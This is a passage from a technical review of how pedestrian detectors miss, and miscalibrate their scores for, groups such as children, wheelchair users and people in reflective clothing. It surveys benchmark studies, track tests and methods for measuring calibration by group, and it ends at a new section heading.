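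Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found instead that their networks' outputs tended to move towards a constant as images or texts became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best prediction possible without looking at the input, which for a classifier is the share of each class in the training data. The pattern appeared across eight datasets and several kinds of network, but not for inputs designed to fool the network.

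One explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the network's later layers. The output then depends mostly on the bias terms, the constants added at each layer. When the signal was removed, these constants alone produced an output close to each class's share of the training data.

The two findings are compatible because the theorem describes the limit of unbounded scaling, while Kang and colleagues describe a tendency on realistic data. In Hein and colleagues' experiments, average confidence fell on unfamiliar images but stayed far above 0.10.

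A pedestrian detector that returns to its average score on unfamiliar inputs could confidently miss unfamiliar people. If one in 1,000 training regions contains a person, the best constant score is 0.001, so the score for an unfamiliar person would drift towards a confident "background". The constant would be higher if the engineers gave people extra weight in the loss. Kang and colleagues suggest choosing a loss whose best constant prediction is a safe decision. They showed in classification experiments that a network can learn to abstain on unfamiliar inputs this way, but they did not test detectors.

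### People without labels count as background

A group can also appear in the training images without labels. Detectors learn to treat everything outside the annotators' boxes as background, as Riedlinger and colleagues note. This includes any person the annotators overlooked or were told to skip.

Suppose 80% of the regions with a wheeled frame contain a person, but annotators box only a quarter of those people. The label "person" then appears on 20% of the regions, and the score that minimises the cross-entropy loss is 0.20. If annotators box none of these people, the loss-minimising score is 0. Adding images labelled the same way only reinforces the wrong score.

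If the calibration data have the same omissions, a score of 0.20 will look perfectly calibrated. If the test data have them too, a correct box around an unlabelled wheelchair user will count as a false alarm. The dataset review described earlier found such omissions to be common in standard benchmarks, although it did not single out wheelchair users.

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of detectors in new conditions, describes automatic labelling methods in which a trained detector labels new images and then learns from its own labels. These methods inherit omissions in the original labels and can amplify them.

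### What happens to calibration in new conditions

Most experiments on missing data change the weather, the camera or the style of the images rather than the kind of person. They therefore give only indirect evidence about groups missing from the training data, but they do show whether a model calibrated on familiar data stays calibrated on unfamiliar data.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of calibration methods on distorted data. It applied 16 types of distortion, such as noise and blur, at five strengths to the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Before any correction, a CIFAR-10 classifier had a median ECE of 0.127 across the distorted sets, and an ECE of at least 0.288 on the worst quarter of them. Temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted images, reduced these figures to 0.049 and 0.180, which still left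 large errors under strong distortion. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks did better, at 0.037 and 0.110. On advertisement-click data, temperature scaling slightly raised the median ECE, from 0.097 to 0.113.

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports a digit classifier with an ECE of 1.5% on data similar to its calibration data and 16.2% on digits from another dataset. Some methods try to account for such a change in advance by giving more weight to the calibration examples that most resemble the new images. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that the labels still come from the old domain, where the network is more accurate, so these methods overestimate its accuracy on the new images.

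Results for detectors are more mixed. Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on the clear daytime images and tested them without adjustment on fog, rain, snow and night scenes from another dataset. The ECE figures pool cars, buses, trucks and people. The last two columns give the share of labelled people that each detector found.

| Detector | ECE, clear | ECE, night | People found, clear | People found, night |
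|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.014 | 45% | 25% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.014 | 54% | 32% |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.014 | 55% | 36% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.256 | 59% | 39% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.579 | 55% | 31% |

Calibration worsened for Faster R-CNN and DETR but improved slightly for the three YOLO detectors, although the YOLO detectors found far fewer people. Mahin and colleagues interpret the low ECE as a sign of reliable confidence. That is true only of the detected boxes, because ECE doesn't count the people the detectors missed. The pooled ECE is also a poor measure of calibration for people in particular, because the night images contain 2,000 cars and 829 people.

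The fog results show how an average over classes can hide a loss in one class. For the three YOLO detectors, average precision (a standard accuracy measure that covers all thresholds) fell by at most 0.15% when averaged over the four classes, and it did not fall at all for two of the detectors. For people, it fell by 10% to 13%. A large apparent gain on buses offset this loss, but the fog images contain only 23 buses.

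Scores can also become too low in new conditions. Taylor and colleagues trained a model to estimate the probability that each box from a fixed detector is correct. On new images from the same driving dataset, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.11 percentage points. On fog images from another dataset, boxes with an estimated probability near 9.1% were correct about 17% of the time. *RoboJev* (2026), a model that judges whether a robot has completed its task, had an ECE of 0.032 on one type of robot and 0.148 in unfamiliar settings, where its scores were often too low. Lowering every score in unfamiliar conditions would make these errors worse.

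### Thresholds chosen on familiar data

The operating threshold is also chosen using familiar data. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) measured how much the best threshold changes when images are degraded, in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*. They kept one small person detector fixed and applied 17 types of degradation to 1,650 test images. They judged thresholds by the F1 score, which combines the share of reported boxes that are correct with the share of people found. The best threshold was about 0.27 on clean images and about 0.05 on heavily pixelated ones.

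Using the clean-image threshold for every condition lowered the average F1 score only slightly, from 0.662 with the best threshold for each condition to 0.641. Taylor and colleagues likewise found that separate thresholds for each type of weather hardly changed the combined penalty for misses and false alarms. But at night, their clear-day threshold led to far more misses than its limit allowed.

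These results differ because they come from different measures. When scores fall, a fixed threshold produces more misses and fewer false alarms. A measure that adds the two together may barely change, even when misses alone far exceed their limit. Taylor and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a detector, tested on a different driving dataset with its original thresholds, missed 58% of the objects while only 13% of its reported boxes were wrong.

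Even detectors of the same design can need different confidence thresholds. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) measured the highest threshold at which each detector still found practically all pedestrians in the foreground. This threshold varied greatly between training runs with the same type of feature extractor, so engineers have to set it separately for each trained detector.

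### When no candidate box exists

Lowering the threshold helps only if the detector has produced a candidate box for the missed person. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested this by cutting familiar objects out of ordinary photographs, pasting them onto unfamiliar natural backgrounds and running five detectors with a threshold of 0.25. Missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector, while false alarms fell by 33% to 61%.

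Rotating an object within its original scene nearly doubled the misses on average but barely changed the number of false alarms. The researchers' analysis suggests that most of the newly missed objects had no valid candidate box, rather than a valid box with a low score. Pasting and rotating can leave visible traces, so the researchers also analysed unedited photographs and found the same pattern for objects in unusual settings. Training on images with altered surroundings recovered part of the lost performance.

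Taylor and colleagues found a similar limit on real roads. Even when they kept every box with a score of 0.001 or more, the detector missed 11% to 18% of the objects. Recalibration cannot correct these misses because the objects have no score to adjust. Deshmukh and colleagues make the general point that if a detector's first stage proposes no box for an object, improving the later stages cannot recover it.

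### Giving empty space a probability

Riedlinger and colleagues designed their detector for exactly this problem. It estimates a density of objects, λ, at every point of the image. Adding up the density over a patch *A* gives the expected number of object centres in it, and the probability that the patch contains none is

$$P(\text{no object centre in }A)=\exp\left(-\int_A\lambda(\xi)\,d\xi\right).$$

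If the expected number of people in a patch of street is 0.02, the probability that the patch is empty is 98%. If the expected number is 0.5, the probability is 61%. A person can therefore lower this probability even if the detector draws no box around them. The formula comes from the Poisson process, a statistical model for points scattered independently over an area.

During training, the part of the loss that concerns object centres is

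$$\int_{\text{image}}\lambda(\xi)\,d\xi-\sum_i\ln\lambda(\xi_i),$$

where the points $\xi_i$ are the centres of the labelled objects. The first term pushes the density down everywhere, and the second pushes it up at the labelled centres.

The researchers tested the model on Cityscapes images from cities that were not in the training data, drawing 50 random patches per image. For patches of 1,000 pixels, its ECE was between 0.002 and 0.003, compared with 0.06 to 0.22 for models that assign a class to each pixel. To get a probability for a whole patch from those models, the researchers multiplied the pixel probabilities as if they were independent. If each of 1,000 pixels has a 99.9% chance of being road, the product is 37%, so these models greatly underestimated the chance that a patch of road was empty. The errors of 0.07 to 0.11 mentioned earlier come from a harder version of the test, in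 which no part of an object's box may overlap the patch.

The low ECE is weaker evidence of good calibration than it looks, because most random patches are empty. In an image with 20 road users, a patch of 1,000 pixels contains a road user's centre about 1% of the time, so a model that gave every patch a 99% chance of being empty would also be nearly calibrated. The reliability diagram is better evidence because it shows each range of probabilities separately. Its points lie near the diagonal, although Riedlinger and colleagues note some remaining miscalibration in the middle bins. But the diagram also averages over all patches, and patches with wheelchair users would hardly affect it.

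The model still learns what counts as an object from the labelled training images. An unlabelled person lowers the density at that spot, as an empty road would. If the network has learned to treat wheelchair users as background, it may assign an expected count of 0.01 to a patch that contains one, and the formula then gives a 99% probability that the patch is empty. Riedlinger and colleagues state that their model covers only aleatoric uncertainty and would need another method, such as a Bayesian approximation, to account for missing data.

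## What has been measured on real pedestrians?

Since 2019, researchers have compared how often detectors miss different kinds of pedestrians. The clearest difference is by age, with children missed more often than adults. Differences by gender and skin tone are smaller and less consistent, while pose, hidden legs and reflective clothing can have large effects. None of the studies below gives a miss rate for wheelchair users filmed from a car. Nearly all of them count misses and do not show whether the confidence scores are calibrated for each group.

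### The first studies, in 2019

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) examined skin tone in BDD100K, a large set of street images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. Annotators sorted people into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups using the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical classification of six skin types. They could not classify small figures consistently, so the study kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. That left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in the validation images.

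Eight detectors trained on everyday photographs had an average precision of 92.0% for lighter-skinned people and 91.4% for darker-skinned people under the usual matching rule, an IoU of at least 0.5. With a stricter rule of 0.75, the figures were 67.1% and 55.9%. The detectors therefore found people in both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. Leaving out partly hidden people did not close the gap under the stricter rule.

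Wilson and colleagues acknowledged that 100 people can show little. They put the margin of error at 17 points for the darker-skinned group and 8 points for the lighter-skinned group, and estimated that confirming a 5-point gap would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. They also retrained one detector with triple weight on darker-skinned people in the training loss. Under the stricter rule, average precision rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people, so the gap narrowed only slightly, from 6.3 to 5.1 points.

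Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, compared 33 detection methods, most of them older than today's neural networks, on 589 people in ordinary urban photographs. The 24 best methods all missed children more often than adults. Across all 33, the average miss rate was 4 percentage points higher for children than for adults, or about 1.3 times as high. The difference between women and men was about 1 point and not statistically significant.

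Only 7% of the boxes, about 41, showed children. Brandão's significance test compared the 33 methods with one another, all run on the same few children. The test is good evidence that the methods perform similarly on these children, but weaker evidence about children in general.

### Eight detectors and 591 children

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of age, gender and skin tone. The figures here come from its 2024 version. The researchers ran eight trained detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. They kept people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing hidden, and two annotators independently labelled each person's apparent gender and age group. This produced 16,070 gender labels and 20,115 age labels, 591 of them for children.

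Every detector missed children significantly more often than adults. The average miss rate was 43.89% for children and 23.75% for adults, a gap of 20.14 percentage points.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Children ÷ adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 3.1 |
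| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 1.4 |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 1.5 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 1.4 |

A ratio close to 1 can mean that a detector is bad at finding people in every group. The two detectors with the fewest misses overall have the largest ratios, but they also miss the fewest children of the eight, about a quarter of them, compared with more than 60% for PRNet. Brandão noticed the same pattern in the 2019 comparison, where the best method had a very large relative gap but found more children than the next-best method.

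The detectors missed women 1.19 percentage points more often than men, but the difference was not significant. In daylight the miss rates were almost identical, at 17.3% and 17.2%. After dark they were 36.6% for women and 33.2% for men, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors.

On average, the detectors missed 30.15% of lighter-skinned people and 29.71% of darker-skinned people, a gap of 0.44 points. At night the gap widened to 3.16 points in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. The published percentages imply that only 119 of the darker-skinned people appeared in night images. At a miss rate of 44%, a sample that size has a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

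This conflicts with the 2019 result less than it may seem to. Both studies took their skin-tone labels from BDD100K, and Li and colleagues report the same counts as Wilson and colleagues' training images, 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people. Li and colleagues counted a person as found when the overlap was above 0.5. Wilson and colleagues had also found almost no gap at that level, and the difference they reported was in how tightly the boxes fitted.

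### Does size explain the gap for children?

Children are shorter than adults, so their boxes are usually smaller, and detectors have more trouble with small boxes. Li and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for the 20-point gap. They show that both children and missed pedestrians tend to have small boxes, but they do not compare children with adults of the same height in the image. The gap is therefore not adjusted for size, and an unknown part of it is due to size.

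Whether to remove the effect of size depends on the question. A child 1.2 metres tall at a distance of 10 metres appears as tall in the image as a 1.8-metre adult at 15 metres. If the detector misses both equally often, size in the image accounts for the gap in miss rates between children and adults. But the driver has less room to stop for the child, and a car approaching a child and an adult side by side would still be more likely to miss the child. The uncorrected gap is therefore the relevant one for safety, while researchers deciding whether more images of children would help need the comparison at equal height in the image.

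Size is also only one possible explanation. Brandão points out that children run, play and bend down more than adults, and that they are less common in photographs, partly because they are in school during working hours.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the small number of children in the test data had distorted their result. They randomly discarded up to 80% of the adults and recalculated the miss rates. The gap hardly changed, so the imbalance in the test data did not create it. The check did not test the effect of imbalance in the training data, because the detectors stayed the same.

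### When the test data lack a group

Three of the four datasets, CityPersons and the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons, came from European cities. Li and colleagues did not label skin tone in these three because they found too few darker-skinned people. The study's skin-tone result therefore comes entirely from the American images, which make up 2,233 of its 8,311 images.

This is the kind of gap in test data described in the previous section. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of people in Germany have dark skin. If that share held across all three datasets, about 136 of the 13,632 people with age labels would have dark skin. A miss rate near 30% measured on 136 people has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so only a large difference would be detectable.

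Li and colleagues left disability out of their study because, they write, annotators cannot identify it consistently in images from vehicle cameras. A wheelchair is easier to see than many other signs of disability, but the four datasets had no wheelchair labels and the study added none.

### Pose, viewing angle and hidden joints

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* avoids the shortage of labels by using groups that a program can derive from the annotations. Its dataset covers 31 European cities. The annotations mark 17 points on each body, such as knees and elbows, and record which points are hidden and which direction the person faces. The study includes 194,909 pedestrians taller than 60 pixels and tests eight detectors, five designed for pedestrians and three versions of the general-purpose detector YOLOv12.

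The average differences at a threshold of 0.25, where the overall miss rate was 22.5%, were as follows.

| Comparison | Difference in miss rate |
|---|---|
| Legs straight and together, compared with legs apart or bent | 6.8 points higher |
| Elbows straight, compared with at least one bent | 4.9 points higher |
| Seen from the side, compared with the front | 3.0 points higher |
| Seen from the side, compared with the back | 6.3 points higher |
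| An ankle, knee or hip hidden, compared with visible | 21.1 points higher |
| A wrist, elbow or shoulder hidden, compared with visible | 12.2 points higher |
| An eye, ear or the nose hidden, compared with visible | 4.7 points higher |

The side view is particularly important because people crossing in front of a car are usually side-on to it. The largest effect appears when the legs are hidden, and a parked car often hides the legs of someone about to step into the road.

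Size does not explain the pose results. When the researchers repeated the analysis on people taller than 110 pixels, roughly half of the total, every difference kept its direction, and the gaps between side views and the other two views widened slightly.

Rarity does not explain these differences well either. About three quarters of the people had straight elbows, yet detectors missed them more often than the quarter with bent elbows. People seen from behind were the smallest of the three viewing-direction groups and the easiest to detect. These shares are from the test images and may differ in the training images, but a group can be common and still be hard to detect. A person standing with legs together and arms down has a plainer outline, which may look more like a post.

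Further training on CityPersons narrowed some gaps and widened others for the small version of YOLOv12. At a threshold of 0.75, the gap for straight elbows fell from 7.7 to 4.3 points, but the gap between side and back views grew from 7.7 to 11.5.

The pose categories would also hide how often wheelchair users are missed. Anyone with a knee bent by more than 12 degrees is put in the group "legs apart or bent", which the researchers treat as an approximation of walking. A seated person would therefore count as walking, and that group is so large that wheelchair users would barely affect its miss rate.

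### Reflective clothing on the test track

Track tests measure what a complete car does, which makes them more realistic than image benchmarks in one respect but harder to interpret. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation that rates cars for safety, tested three 2023 models at night. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) describes the 167 trials, in which each car approached a crossing adult mannequin at 25 miles per hour. The mannequin wore black clothing, white clothing, a reflective running jacket over black, or black clothing with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Such strips help human drivers recognise a moving person.

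The Subaru Forester hit the mannequin in 2% of its trials, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average speed reduction for each condition. The figures below are for low beams.

| Car and crosswalk lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
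| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

With no street lighting, the Honda did not brake for plain black clothing either, so its failure to brake in the dark cannot be attributed to the strips. The best evidence against the strips comes from conditions in which the car did respond to plain black. At 20 lux, the level US authorities recommend for crosswalks, the Mazda slowed by 84% before reaching a mannequin in black, but it did not slow at all when the researchers added strips to the same clothes.

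Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have registered the strips as separate pieces instead of one human shape. They ran at most three trials per condition and did no significance tests. They also left open whether real safety workwear, which has strips on bright fluorescent material, would cause the same problem.

ADAC, the German motoring club, tested such workwear in autumn 2026 with a Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. According to *ADAC-Studie* (2026), a news report based on the club's press release, the testers first found the highest speed at which each car could avoid, in the dark, a mannequin without reflective clothing, and then changed the clothing.

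All six cars avoided an adult in an ordinary high-visibility vest. When the adult wore the standard workwear of builders, police and rescue workers, almost all the cars recognised the adult too late or not at all. Every car recognised a child in dark clothes, but every car except the Mercedes failed when the child wore reflective clothing and a school bag. Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht* reports that the Mercedes also had trouble with the adult in workwear.

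This design compares each car with itself. It is also demanding, because at the highest speed a car can manage, even a short delay causes a collision. In the child test, the mannequin gained both a bag and reflective clothing, so the result does not separate their effects.

ADAC's experts suspect that reflective strips close to the ground cause the problem, a spokesman said in wallstreet-online's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*. That would fit the contrast between the vest and the workwear. The club attributes the problem more to the software that classifies road users than to the sensors. Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí* adds that some of the cars combine a camera with radar, while others use only cameras. It also reports that ADAC did not establish a specific cause for any car. The club still advises people to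 wear reflective clothing because human drivers see it much better.

Neither test shows that missing training data caused the failures. A car may fail to brake because the detector produced no box, because the box scored below the threshold, or because later software classified the person as outside the car's path. A reflective strip bright enough to wash out part of the camera image could cause a miss even if the training data contained many road workers. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need the detector's scores from inside the car and a comparison of the same detector before and after training on people in reflective clothing.

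The tests show a gap in how organisations evaluate cars. The mannequins in IIHS's standard test wear black shirts and blue trousers, and the CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the night version. Kidd and Spivey warn that standardised mannequins may encourage manufacturers to design systems narrowly around them. Europe's Euro NCAP test programme includes pedestrians at night but does not yet vary their clothing, according to Auto.cz.

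### Datasets with mobility aids

*Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (Ni, Kühnel and Jiang, 2025) cites a mortality rate 36% higher for wheelchair users than for standing pedestrians in accidents involving cars. Yet Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) write in *PMMA* that the well-known driving datasets mainly use broad categories such as pedestrian, cyclist and car, without separating people who use mobility aids. Earlier datasets that do separate them show hospital interiors or computer-generated streets, or are not public.

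Liu and colleagues made a dataset of more than 28,000 images in a university car park in Montréal, using a camera on a four-metre pole. Graduate students, none of whom used mobility aids in daily life, acted out scenes with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. The dataset's nine categories include people alone in a wheelchair, people pushing an empty one, and people walking without any aid.

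For seven detectors trained on these images, wheelchair users were among the easiest categories to detect and cane users were the hardest. YOLOX, one of the best, had an average precision of 88.9% for people alone in a wheelchair, 66.2% for pedestrians without an aid and 16.2% for cane users, at the usual overlap threshold of 0.5. The figure for cane users is low mostly because of confusion with pedestrians without an aid. This counts as an error in the test, but a car that made the same mistake would still have detected a person.

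The wheelchair result suggests that a detector with enough examples can recognise wheelchair users well, but the test was easy. The researchers filmed everything on one day with the same few wheelchairs, and some of the test images come from a recording that also supplied training images. They did not measure how well the detectors found wheelchair users before this training, so the result does not show the effect of missing data.

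Ni and colleagues collected 11,196 thermal images from cameras on poles at a road junction, in all four seasons and at different times of day. Their 12 classes include people with wheelchairs, crutches, walking sticks and white canes. Although the researchers designed the dataset around people with restricted mobility, these people are still much rarer in it than other pedestrians. The researchers warn that detectors may learn the rare classes poorly.

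The category "wheelchair user" also contains subgroups. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, note that existing datasets label the presence of a wheelchair but not its type. They assembled 467 photographs to test whether a vehicle could recognise the type of chair before its user boards. All four of their models recognised powered wheelchairs less reliably than manual ones. The best identified 95% of the manual chairs and 84% of the powered ones. Every photograph contained a wheelchair and the models only classified its type, so these results don't measure how often a detector would miss the user in traffic.

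### Unexpected movement

Jutta Treviranus, a Canadian specialist in inclusive design, describes a still narrower group in *Sidewalk Toronto and Why Smarter is Not Better* (2018). Treviranus tested learning models for automated vehicles at intersections by showing them a friend who moves backwards in her wheelchair by pushing with her feet. All the models would have driven on and hit her. The developers said the models were immature and would improve with more data about wheelchairs. When Treviranus retested them after this training, they made the same decision with greater confidence.

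Treviranus suspected that the models had learned how wheelchairs usually move and expected this one to travel the other way. This is plausible because examples of people moving forwards would strengthen the wrong prediction for someone moving backwards. But the account is an anecdote without named models or scores, and the error seems to be more about predicting movement than detecting people. It illustrates how adding data for a broad group could harm a small group within it, but doesn't show how often this happens.

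Designers can also leave out a group by assumption. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The software had detected her but kept changing its classification. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) quotes an account in which the software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, with varying predictions of her path.

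The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, found that the system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The cause it identified was a decision about what to expect on the road, which more images alone would not have corrected. The effect was similar to that of a data gap, because the system had no suitable category for someone in plain view.

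### Misses by group and calibration by group

A miss rate shows only whether each score falls above or below one threshold. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* reports results at four thresholds, which gives more information about the scores. The results for leg position with the large version of YOLOv12 are as follows.

| Threshold | Overall miss rate | Extra misses with legs together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 4.6 points |
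| 0.25 | 18.9% | 12.1 points |
| 0.50 | 27.5% | 14.8 points |
| 0.75 | 51.3% | 15.7 points |

At a threshold of 0, a miss means that no candidate box fitted the person. Any additional misses at higher thresholds come from fitting boxes that scored too low. People with their legs together made up 38.9% of the total, so the table implies that about 53% of them had a fitting box with a score below 0.75, compared with about 42% of the others. Most of the gap at the highest threshold is therefore due to lower scores, and treating the scores differently could in principle reduce it.

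Lower scores may still be calibrated, however. If upright shapes with a plain outline are posts more often than other candidates are, a calibrated detector should score them lower. The study could not check this because false detections have no annotated pose. Li and colleagues also had to leave false detections out of their comparison of groups.

Pathiraja and colleagues come closer to measuring confidence scores directly. They propose comparing a detector's average confidence on correct boxes between groups, and apply this to a detection transformer using labelled photographs and a driving simulator. This would show whether a detector that finds two groups equally often gives one consistently lower scores.

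Average confidence on correct boxes can still miss a calibration error. Suppose a detector reports 100 boxes on shapes with a wheeled frame and 100 on other upright shapes, all with a score of 0.8. If 50 of the first set and 80 of the second are correct, the average is 0.8 for both sets, even though the scores are 0.3 too high for the first and right for the second. Pathiraja and colleagues also measure average confidence on false detections, and in heavy fog they found some with confidence as high as 0.8. That average doesn't show what share of the boxes are false.

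Ahmed and colleagues collected 467 photographs, which include the empty wheelchairs that a calibration test for wheelchair users would need. Each photograph has a label for whether the chair is occupied, and the annotators agreed on this label in all 102 photographs that two people checked. But the researchers evaluated only whether models could distinguish manual chairs from powered ones. They did not run a pedestrian detector on the photographs, and doing so would reveal little about scores on the road, because there are so few photographs and many were taken indoors.

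## How can local miscalibration be found and measured?

The most direct way to look for local miscalibration is to group a detector's boxes by a known feature and compare scores with outcomes within each group. The feature must be available for false alarms as well as for real people, and each group needs enough boxes. When nobody has listed the groups, researchers can compare each case with similar ones or search the data for places where the scores are wrong. None of these methods can measure the error for a group missing from the labelled data.

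### Checking a known feature

Kelly and Smyth (2022), in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, check calibration along one variable, such as a patient's age. At each value *v* of the variable, they compare the classifier's accuracy with its average confidence in its own answers:

$$\text{VCE}(v)=\bigl|\text{accuracy at }v-\text{average score at }v\bigr|.$$

One example is a neural network that predicts heart disease from patient records. After Platt scaling, its ECE was 0.74 percentage points, but its average error by age was 2.04 points. The scores were too low for younger patients and too high for older ones, by 5 points or more at some ages. A recalibrated network that predicts income from census records had an average error by age of 9.6 points, and an error of 23 points at the worst age.

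Kelly and Smyth prove that a yes-or-no classifier can have an ECE of zero and still have an average calibration error of 25 percentage points when cases are grouped by a variable such as age. The reverse can also happen. A classifier might report 50% confidence for half the people of every age and 100% for the rest, and be right 75% of the time in both groups. Its calibration error by age is then zero, but its ECE is 25 points. A thorough check therefore sorts cases by both the variable and the score.

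For detectors, local miscalibration can be measured with the binning by box position and size described earlier, which Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*. They ran three detectors on a standard set of photographs of everyday objects and found that one detector's calibration error rose towards the edges of the image. They point out that a pedestrian who suddenly steps off the roadside often appears near those edges.

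The table gives the D-ECE in percentage points before and after histogram binning that used only the score. The IoU threshold for counting a box as correct was 0.6.

| Detector | Binned by score | Binned by score and position | Binned by score and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 19.2 → 0.9 | 18.9 → 5.1 | 18.3 → 5.2 |
| R-FCN | 11.7 → 1.2 | 11.6 → 5.4 | 10.5 → 4.3 |
| SSD | 6.6 → 1.3 | 8.3 → 5.8 | 11.4 → 10.7 |

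For SSD, recalibration removed most of the error in the first column but barely changed the error by box size. Anyone who looked only at the first column would have concluded that the scores were nearly right.

The columns should not be compared with one another, as Küppers and colleagues warn, because the first has 20 bins and the others have 512 each. Bins with few boxes can look miscalibrated by chance. If a perfectly calibrated detector scores eight boxes at 0.5, the observed precision will differ from 0.5 by 14 percentage points on average. With 100 boxes, the average difference is 4 points.

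To limit this noise, the researchers left out every bin with fewer than eight boxes. This makes the D-ECE more stable but also excludes unusual combinations of position and size, so a rare group whose boxes have an unusual shape could disappear from the measurement.

### False alarms have no group label

Every box has a position and a size, but annotators record wheelchair use only for real people. A false alarm matches no annotated object, so it has no group label.

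The 10,000 regions from the earlier example show how much this matters. All of them score 0.10, 160 show a person with a wheeled frame, and 9,000 show no person. Suppose annotators have labelled the wheeled frame for those 160 people, and *f* of the 9,000 empty regions also show one. The observed frequency for the group is then

$$\frac{160}{160+f}.$$

The annotations do not determine *f*. If *f* is zero, the frequency is 100%, and if *f* is 9,000, the frequency is 1.7%. The score of 0.10 would be correct if *f* were 1,440. Ordinary pedestrian annotations therefore can't show whether the score is far too low, correct or too high.

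Labelling a sample of the false alarms narrows this range. Suppose annotators look at 1,000 of the 9,000 empty regions, chosen at random, and find four with a wheeled frame. They would then estimate *f* as 36, which gives a frequency of 82%. Because of chance variation in the sample, the true frequency could be anywhere from about 63% to 94%, but even the lower figure is far above 0.10. A day of extra labelling could settle this case, provided that the original annotators had not overlooked many wheelchair users.

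Grouping whole images takes less work, and it puts the false alarms in an image in the same group as everything else in it. Zhang and Su grouped their infrared images by how strongly the people stood out from their surroundings. The uncorrected detector's localisation-aware error was 6.9 points in the group with the least contrast and 6.5 in each of the other two. Grouping by image works well for conditions that affect the whole scene, such as darkness or fog, but poorly for wheelchair users, because an image with one wheelchair user may contain thirty boxes on other things.

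Checks of calibration by group also leave out people without a candidate box, so auditors still need the group's miss rate.

### Gaps that come from the measurement

Small differences between groups can result from how researchers decide which boxes are correct. Zhang and Su compared two rules for boxes on tiny figures. Among the boxes that training had matched to a person, 80.2% passed the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, and 97.1% passed a threshold based on distance. If the average score of those boxes were 0.90, the detector would look about 10 points overconfident under the first rule and about 7 points underconfident under the second.

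The IoU test is stricter for small figures, which could distort a comparison of children with adults. Children's scores could appear too high even if the detector estimates the presence of a person equally well for both groups. Comparing figures of the same height in the image would remove most of this effect.

The measured gap between score and outcome also depends on whether it is averaged over boxes or images. For one version of the infrared detector, the average gap was 10.5 points when each box counted equally and 8.1 points when each image did. Zhang and Su attribute such differences mostly to images with unusually many boxes. In a small group, a few crowded scenes can supply most of the boxes, so an average over boxes mainly reflects those scenes.

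Errors in the code can be even more damaging. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, audited a detector of manipulated faces and at first found significant differences in calibration by gender, age and skin appearance. The differences came from a fault in a common way of computing the ECE, which sorts cases by score and divides them into bins with equal numbers of cases. Recalibration often gives many cases the same score, and the sorting routine leaves these tied cases in file order. If the file lists all real images before all fakes, the bins contain only real images or only fakes, and each bin looks badly miscalibrated.

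In one instance, the recalibrated score was 0.838 for every image, and 83.0% of the images were fakes. The correct ECE is therefore 0.008, but the faulty code returned 0.268. Once Biswas distributed the tied cases at random, none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. Isotonic regression and histogram binning both produce many ties, so audits of recalibrated pedestrian detectors could have the same fault.

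### Local calibration error

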